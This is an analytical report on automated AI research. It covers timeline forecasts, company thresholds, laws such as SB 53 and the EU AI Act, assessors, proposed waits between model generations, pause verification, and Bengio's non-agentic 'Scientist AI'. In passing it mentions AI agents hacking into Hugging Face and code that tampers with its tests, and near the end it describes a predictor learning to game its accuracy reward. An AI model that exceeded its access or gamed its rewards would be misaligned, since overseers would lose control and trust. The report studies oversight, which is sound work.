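The earliest of these forecasts comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which automated research leads to an intelligence explosion. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

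Less than three months earlier, the group's most bullish member, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given a superhuman AI researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The main reason for the change was METR's study of Anthropic. METR estimated that AI progress at the company was about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is

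2^0.8 ≈ 1.7

so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Even the group's most aggressive model had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. A 1.7-fold increase in overall progress is also a much bigger change than making each employee 1.7 times as productive.

Lifland and colleagues then estimated the date in several ways.

| Method | When a superhuman AI researcher arrives |
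|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the rise in Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing gain in research speed per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Use the group's full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

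The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several depend on recent data from Anthropic. The last one also keeps only the model runs that match METR's estimate, so if that estimate is wrong, it keeps the wrong runs. The date moved later when the group also required a modest speed-up of 1.2 in May, because this implied slower growth.

METR is very uncertain about its estimate and would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. If the true figure is 1.3 and AI still accounts for 80% of the acceleration, AI has made progress only about 1.2 times as fast. That would be a much weaker reason to expect a superhuman researcher in 2027.

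In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) also responded to METR's study, though she had not worked on it or seen the redacted parts. Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed that threshold. She also says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Whether it will compound depends on the returns to research effort and on computing power, and a few months of data from one company aren't enough to tell.

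### What 25 researchers said

Researchers who work on AI disagree about timing too. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each, for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Eleven were current or former research scientists at frontier companies, and nine were academics, including five PhD students. The others worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

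Twenty of the 25 participants in a study by Field and colleagues named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. This share can't be generalized to all AI researchers, because people who dismissed the idea of self-improving AI would have been less likely to end up in the study. Field and colleagues found some participants through papers and workshops on the subject, and others by asking participants to recommend people who had thought deeply about it. They invited 182 people, and only about one in seven took part.

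Seventeen participants described much the same path, in which AI would first speed up coding, then take on parts of a research project under human direction, and finally run whole research cycles itself. They disagreed about when this would happen and what would follow. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at frontier companies were.

Company researchers may know more, because they use models before the public does and see how much those models help. They also have more reason to believe in the project, because they have given it years of work and may become rich from it. Academics have less at stake in the companies' success but usually have to judge their progress from published results. The interviews can't show whether access to models or personal stake matters more.

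Outsiders may have even less information in future. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only four expected a public release. The most common reason was that a company would not want to help its competitors. Ten participants also mentioned limited computing power, since a company might gain more by using its chips for research than by selling access to them. But ten mentioned pressure to release the models, because companies need revenue to keep their investors happy. If the best models stay private, METR's measurements of public models could lag well behind the systems doing the research.

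Participants in the Georgetown workshop on automated AI research, held in July 2025, agreed that frontier companies were already using AI in their research and would use it more as it improved. They disagreed about how far automation would go. The workshop's report warned that new evidence might not settle this disagreement, because people who start from different assumptions can explain the same data in different ways.

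### The case for later dates

Ramez Naam, an author and investor, makes the most detailed argument that forecasts based on time horizons are too early. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares these forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google have released on how agents perform in their own staff's work. The horizon he uses is the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. According to Faisal, the internal horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google.

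A constant gap would delay automation but not prevent it. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which take about 18 months at METR's recent pace. But Naam also finds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If that continues, the delay will keep growing too.

The 80% standard probably exaggerates the gap. Real requests can be vague, or impossible for anyone. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, so even a very capable agent could have a short horizon. The gap is smaller at the 50% standard. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks, a figure also reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). This suggests a 50% horizon of a little under three hours, roughly a tenth of METR's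 27 hours. At METR's pace, a tenfold gap is about a year of progress.

Naam could not make the same comparison for Anthropic, which has published less detail. One objection he discusses is that Anthropic may be far ahead. He argues that the company should release the data.

Newsroom America reports that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models did badly on METR's open-ended tasks, and that he thinks understanding the models' abilities will take much more work. The November results support sceptics who doubted that success at coding would bring good research judgement. But the models' designs improved a lot in a year, so the results don't show that such judgement is out of reach.

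Doubts about whether AI can have original ideas now look weaker, at least in mathematics. In the spring, Clark noted that nothing more impressive had replaced AlphaGo's "Move 37", an unexpected play from 2016, and he counted this as weak evidence against his own forecast. He also noted that a Gemini model had attempted about 700 open mathematical problems and produced 13 solutions, only one of which the mathematicians found interesting. OpenAI's agents have since resolved the Navier–Stokes problem. A sceptic can still reply that software can check a proof but can't check whether a research direction is a good one.

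François Chollet, an AI researcher cited by Field and colleagues, argues that diminishing returns and other basic constraints would prevent self-improvement from quickly producing systems beyond human control. Nobody has tested this directly, because no AI system has yet done all the research needed to build its successor. Faster progress at Anthropic counts slightly against Chollet's view, but people there still choose the main directions and buy more chips.

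### A slower calendar for physical science

These dates don't apply to a system that has to learn from physical experiments. METR's tasks are mostly software, so a model with a one-month horizon could write a month's worth of code but might not be able to run a yeast experiment. Chan and colleagues warn that even systems better than people at nearly everything might not speed up technological progress much, because running experiments, obtaining specialised materials and getting regulatory approval would still take time.

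If a new drug takes three years to design and seven years to test in patients, AI that reduced the design work to a day would still leave seven years of testing. AI might shorten the trials by choosing better drug candidates or suitable patients, but it couldn't find out in a week whether a drug is safe to take for five years.

Physical experiments would also limit how often a laboratory could build a successor from its own results. OpenAI and Ginkgo's protein study took six months. At the recent pace METR has measured, time horizons more than triple in that time, so the model that designed the first plate could be badly out of date by the last one. The laboratory could switch to a better general model halfway through, but to train a model on its own measurements, it would have to wait for them.

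## Proposed limits on automated research

In 2024 an international group of scientists, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, proposed a red line for AI research: no AI system should be able to improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance.

The red line would rule out a system that builds its successor alone, but it is harder to apply to the research companies already do. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote its own code for 80 rounds after researchers set up the experiment. If their approval of the experiment covers every round, the red line permits almost anything a person has started. If each change needs its own approval, companies that let agents edit training code probably violate it every day. The scientists also had no power to enforce it.

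### From a red line to criteria

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tried to make the idea more precise by defining two thresholds and the safeguards a company should have in place before reaching each one. It drew on a two-day workshop with 20 participants.

A company reaches the lower threshold when losing its AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. It could estimate this from how much AI raises its productivity. If AI makes everyone twice as productive, losing it would halve their output, roughly as losing half the staff would. Anthropic is past the threshold if AI made its researchers 2.5 times as productive, as Kwa estimates, but not if the figure is 1.55, as Redwood Research estimates. The true cut-off may be below a twofold gain, because a company that laid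 off half its staff would keep its best people and have more chips per person.

By then, Clymer and colleagues want developers to understand the safety-critical details of how their models are trained and tested, without relying on AI systems to judge the evidence unless there is a compelling reason to trust them. Developers should also be able to detect agents that misuse large amounts of computing power, for example by starting an unauthorised training run.

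The higher threshold concerns AI agents that could rapidly improve themselves or other systems enough to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. "Rapidly" means within about a year, with help from at most a handful of people with ordinary technical skills, and with less than 100 times the computing power that frontier developers use for training. Before AI reaches this threshold, developers should be telling their governments promptly about any catastrophic risks that emerge, and should have security good enough to stop well-funded hackers and the AI systems themselves from stealing the software.

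This threshold is much harder to check. Nobody can safely run the experiment, so a company would have to forecast the result, and forecasts of self-improvement differ widely. The computing limit is also generous, since very few organisations could afford even one frontier training run, let alone a hundred. Clymer and colleagues describe both thresholds as non-binding communication tools. They also warned in April 2025 that most of the safeguards would take more than two years to prepare, so a company that started only after crossing a threshold would be late.

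### What the companies have promised

Frontier companies have written their own thresholds into their safety frameworks. Pistillo (2026) quotes several of them in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*. The table gives the 2025 versions, which show how differently the companies approached the problem.

| Company | Trigger | What the company has to measure | Promised response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher | AI's ability compared with a junior employee's | Stronger security, and a written case that it has dealt with the risks from misaligned goals |
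| OpenAI, "High" | AI is as useful as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer | Researchers' output compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | AI research is fully automated, or a new generation takes a fifth as long as in 2024 | Time between generations | Stop further development until it has defined adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | AI has made progress substantially faster than it was historically | The pace of AI progress | Stronger security, and a safety review before large-scale internal use |

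Most of these responses protect the model from theft, which matters because a thief could use it to build a better one. They do little to limit how the company itself uses the model. When OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" in November 2026, its researchers could still use the model to work on the next one.

Anthropic has since adopted a trigger that is met when the speed of progress doubles. Cotra thinks this has already happened. METR's study of the company shows how hard the trigger is to apply. By METR's central estimates, Anthropic has reached the threshold if the whole speedup counts, whatever its cause, but not if AI has to account for all of the doubling. Those estimates are also so uncertain that people could dispute whether Anthropic had reached the threshold even if it were clearly defined.

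The company decides whether it has crossed its own threshold, and it can change the framework. A trigger based on pace also takes effect only after progress has accelerated, so the models responsible are already in use.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, goes further than most rules because it covers unreleased models. Large frontier developers must assess and manage catastrophic risk from "internal use" of their models and publish a framework for doing so. They must also send summaries of these assessments to the state. But the law doesn't let California stop a training run, and a company can comply while handing most of its research to AI agents.

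New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, similarly requires large developers to have safety protocols and to report serious incidents. Pistillo and colleagues point out that laws like these mostly don't require specific information about handoff. Chan and colleagues likewise conclude that mandatory reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify which indicators a company must report. They cite, among other work, *Internal deployment gaps in AI regulation* by Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper (2026).

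It is unclear whether the European Union's AI Act applies to companies' internal use of their own AI systems. The Act covers systems that a provider "puts into service", which includes the provider's own use in the EU. It can also apply to a system outside the EU if people use its output in the EU. But Pistillo identifies two exceptions that a company could rely on. One covers systems developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. The other covers research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or goes into service.

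The first exception would be hard to apply to a model that also answers customers' questions, because research isn't its only purpose. It would fit a model that a company built only to do AI research much better, so the exception could be strongest for the system that the 2024 red line was about. Pistillo calls the question open, and regulators could still read the exceptions narrowly.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. Signatories agree to share safety reports with the EU's AI Office. This brings the subject to a regulator's attention, but the office's authority over unreleased models may be disputed.

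Bills in the US Congress would give the government stronger powers. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency orders, and the AI Kill Switch Act would give the Secretary of Homeland Security similar authority. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that federal legislation has largely stalled but could move after Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. The White House may still oppose such legislation.

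### Should the strongest models stay inside?

These gaps matter more if companies stop releasing their best models. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models were safe to release. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Some thought the problems could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop.

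Keeping a model inside the company would prevent criminals from using it for cyberattacks and make it harder for competitors to train on its answers. But it would not slow self-improvement if the company kept using the model for research. Self-improvement could even speed up, since chips that would have served customers could run experiments instead. Outside researchers would also lose the chance to find faults the company missed, and a few people would have sole access to a very capable system. Chan and colleagues warn that people with privileged or secret access could threaten existing institutions, for example by using AI to persuade important decision-makers.

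Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), the company recently paused the general release of new frontier models and has also delayed the full internal deployment of one. Only the delay in internal deployment restricts what the model can do to its successors.

### Reports and resident assessors

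Governments can't enforce a limit on research they know nothing about, so several proposals start with reporting. Chan and colleagues suggest three kinds of information that companies could have to give governments and auditors:

- Figures that help predict whether progress will accelerate, such as how the company divides its research spending among people, experiments and AI agents.
- Signs that an acceleration has begun, such as the share of research contributions that come from AI.
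- Details of oversight, including how the company decides to use a model more widely, where AI influences high-stakes decisions, and any incidents.

The spending figures would be especially useful because economists have had to use 27 observations and a press report to estimate whether thinking can replace experiments. The companies could quickly give them much better data.

Pistillo and colleagues want each company to list the decisions it reserves for people, such as approving a costly training run, deploying a model internally, weakening the monitoring of agents, or retiring a model. The company would report any case in which an agent made one of these decisions anyway. It would also disclose how much computing power agents can spend on experiments without permission, and flag any line of research in which AI leads every task.

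The company would also plant flawed proposals among those that agents send for approval and report how many its staff reject, because a list alone would not show that people exercise any judgement. For example, a planted proposal might recommend releasing a model but omit a failed safety test from the summary. A committee that approves nine out of ten such proposals is not providing much oversight, even if a person signs every form. American clinical laboratories already have to pass a similar test, in which they process samples whose results the regulator knows but the laboratory does not. The company's results would probably overstate how carefully staff review real proposals, since people are more careful when they suspect a test.

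Pistillo and colleagues want a US government body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to develop the standard, and independent assessors to check what companies report. Even perfect reports would not guarantee that a government acts on them.

Some assessors have already started work. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering Apollo Research, METR and two other groups that let it redact confidential information and ask for publication delays. Apollo therefore has a stake both as the group that proposed the reporting standard and as an assessor of a company that would have to meet it.

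Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares these assessors to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. This objection is strong because an assessor who finds a problem at Anthropic can publish it, which might embarrass the company or alarm its investors, but can't order the company to stop a training run. A bank would also find it harder than an AI company to narrow an inspection. Pistillo and colleagues report that METR's study was supposed to verify how much computing power Anthropic gave to safety, but that this check was dropped midway.

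Even so, an assessor without any power could be useful. Someone has to learn how to inspect an AI company before a government can require inspections, and a law passed in 2027 would be much easier to enforce if people had already spent a year doing them.

### A wait between generations

In June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory government testing that would cover automated AI research as well as cyberattacks and biological weapons, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). By the autumn he thought testing was not enough, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he argued that companies should slow down so that safety work could keep up. His main reasons were that AI had begun to accelerate its own development and that OpenAI's agents had hacked into Hugging Face.

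In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on self-improvement. A company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait before using it to improve the next one. Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, which Amodei says it may lengthen.

Usefully, a fixed wait matters more as research gets faster. The table shows how much longer each generation would take if the company could make no progress on the next model during the wait.

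| Time to build a successor without a wait | With 14 days | With 60 days | With 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 days | 1.2 times as long | 1.8 times | 2.2 times |
| 30 days | 1.5 times | 3 times | 4 times |
| 14 days | 2 times | 5.3 times | 7.4 times |

At the present pace, a 14-day wait would have little effect. If generations shrank to two weeks, the wait would halve the pace. It would also guarantee a minimum generation time, which Ord thinks would keep an intelligence explosion from running away. A 14-day wait would limit a company to 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait would limit it to about four.

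These figures exaggerate the effect, because the older model can keep doing research during the wait. A company might also avoid the rule by training a series of models, none of them "significantly" better than the last. The hardest problem may be deciding what counts as forbidden research. Michael Parekh explains in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026) that Anthropic's safety and security teams can use a new model immediately. Suppose they use it to build a better judge of whether code tampers with its tests. That judge would make models safer, but it would also improve the reward signal, so the next model would probably write better code.

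For now, only Anthropic enforces the wait, and it describes its voluntary steps as experiments. Amodei's other principles would give outsiders more control. Companies would have to assess a frontier model's risks when training or internal use begins, and government or licensed testers could block both internal training and releases. Companies whose safety measures had not kept up with their models' capabilities would not be allowed to continue.

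Anthropic has also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times reports that the company used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number is a poor measure of how serious the issues were, but the work is some evidence for Amodei's claim that companies now have useful things to do with extra time.

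### An option to slow down or pause

About 1,337 people, including staff from most of the major Western AI companies, have signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort on pacing AI development. The signatories want tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they are not asking anyone to slow down yet (Clark, *Import AI 467*).

Pacing is different from pausing. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi quotes Daniel Eth, who compares a pause to braking a car, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 miles an hour to 10,000. Someone could therefore support pacing and still want AI to advance as quickly as it does today.

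The statement contains three claims, according to the blog Noahpinion: companies are close to fully automating AI research, this would pose serious risks, and an option to slow down is a good way to address them. Most of the objections concern the third claim, which someone could reject while accepting the first two.

The most practical obstacle to a pause is verification. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Several well-funded companies in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need proof that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree in advance on what would trigger the pause, what would end it and who would settle disputes. Countries took decades to build systems like this for nuclear missiles, and a training run is much easier to hide than a missile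 silo.

Frontier data centres are large enough to photograph by satellite, but the images can't show whether the chips inside are being used to serve customers or train a successor. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* notes that the scale of this infrastructure would complicate efforts to monitor or enforce a slowdown. Chan and colleagues propose more oversight of data centres that run automated AI research, and procedures for pausing particular workloads. Inspectors would then need a way to check what the chips had been used for without seeing the company's secrets.

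If verification fails, the most cautious companies fall behind. Anthropic could pause by itself, but it thinks this would mostly change who was in the lead. This is a fair argument against a long pause by one company, but it also suits a company that makes money by continuing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slower one. He doubts that the industry can police itself, and notes that Amodei did not delay Anthropic's stock-market listing despite his concern.

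Companies might also use safety as an excuse to stop competing. Amodei says some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult and need government support. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption from competition law a ruse. An agreement to wait 60 days before using a new model for research might be justified, but an agreement on prices would not be, and a broad exemption could allow both. A government could avoid this by setting the wait itself, so that companies had nothing to negotiate.

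Limits on automated research would give the government more power. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule could let a government slow down every company except its favourite. Publishing the criteria and applying them to everyone would help, as would letting a company appeal to a court.

Finally, slower research delays any benefits it would have brought. Amodei is well aware of this drawback, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He rejects stopping or pausing as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead, but he thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. His position is hard to fully reconcile with his company's statement that it would be good for the world to have the option of a temporary pause. The difference may be smaller than it sounds, since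 someone who hopes never to pause can still value having the option.

The harm from a delay depends on what AI would have been doing. Holding back a model that could design a cure today delays that cure, but preventing a tenfold acceleration in AI research does much less harm if the resulting cure would still need seven years of clinical trials.

### Could a scientist have no goals?

The limits described so far are meant to control AI systems that may be pursuing goals of their own. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, has instead proposed building a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without trying to achieve anything (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, 2025).

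The design has two main parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data and estimates how likely each one is. An inference system uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. For example, it might estimate a 70% chance that a battery material will crack above 900 °C. The system would not benefit from the material cracking, and it would have no plan that depended on anyone believing its answer. Bengio and colleagues also want to use it as a guard that estimates how likely an AI agent's next action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

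Research requires choosing experiments as well as explaining them, and choosing looks more like pursuing a goal. In the earlier example of the failed battery batches, the Scientist AI could predict the possible results of each test, and a few lines of ordinary code could use those predictions to calculate the expected information gain. Heating the sealed sample would score highest, at 1 bit. The guard would then estimate a 1 in 100 chance that the vessel would burst. If the laboratory allows at most 1 in 1,000, the code would reject that test and choose three inspections instead.

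The predictor only makes predictions, but the laboratory as a whole now behaves like an agent. In each round, it picks the permitted test that would yield the most information. That goal is in the code that picks the top test from the list. This is acceptable when chemists wrote the list and the code can do nothing else, because the goal is visible and anyone can change it or turn it off.

The risk grows with the length of the list. Suppose the code searches a list of designs for a new AI system that includes a million dangerous ones, and the guard misses one dangerous design in 10,000. A hundred dangerous designs would get past it. If dangerous designs also tend to score well, the code could easily choose one of them, even though neither the predictor nor the guard is trying to cause harm. A more accurate guard or a shorter list would reduce the risk.

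Training could also introduce a goal by accident. If developers reward the predictor for its accuracy over many rounds, and its answers influence which tests come next, it may learn to give answers that lead to tests with predictable results. These tests would improve its score, but the chemists would learn very little from them. Developers could avoid this by scoring each prediction separately and keeping the choice of tests out of the training.

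A Scientist AI could therefore direct experiments without its own goals, as long as people write the rule for choosing experiments and keep the options narrow. It would be less suited to running a whole AI research programme, where the options are almost unlimited and the most valuable ideas are ones nobody has listed. It also would not stop a competitor from using agents, or from turning a Scientist AI into an agent by wrapping it in a loop. A cautious company could still use a Scientist AI to examine its agents' proposals for the next training run, and leave the approval to people.
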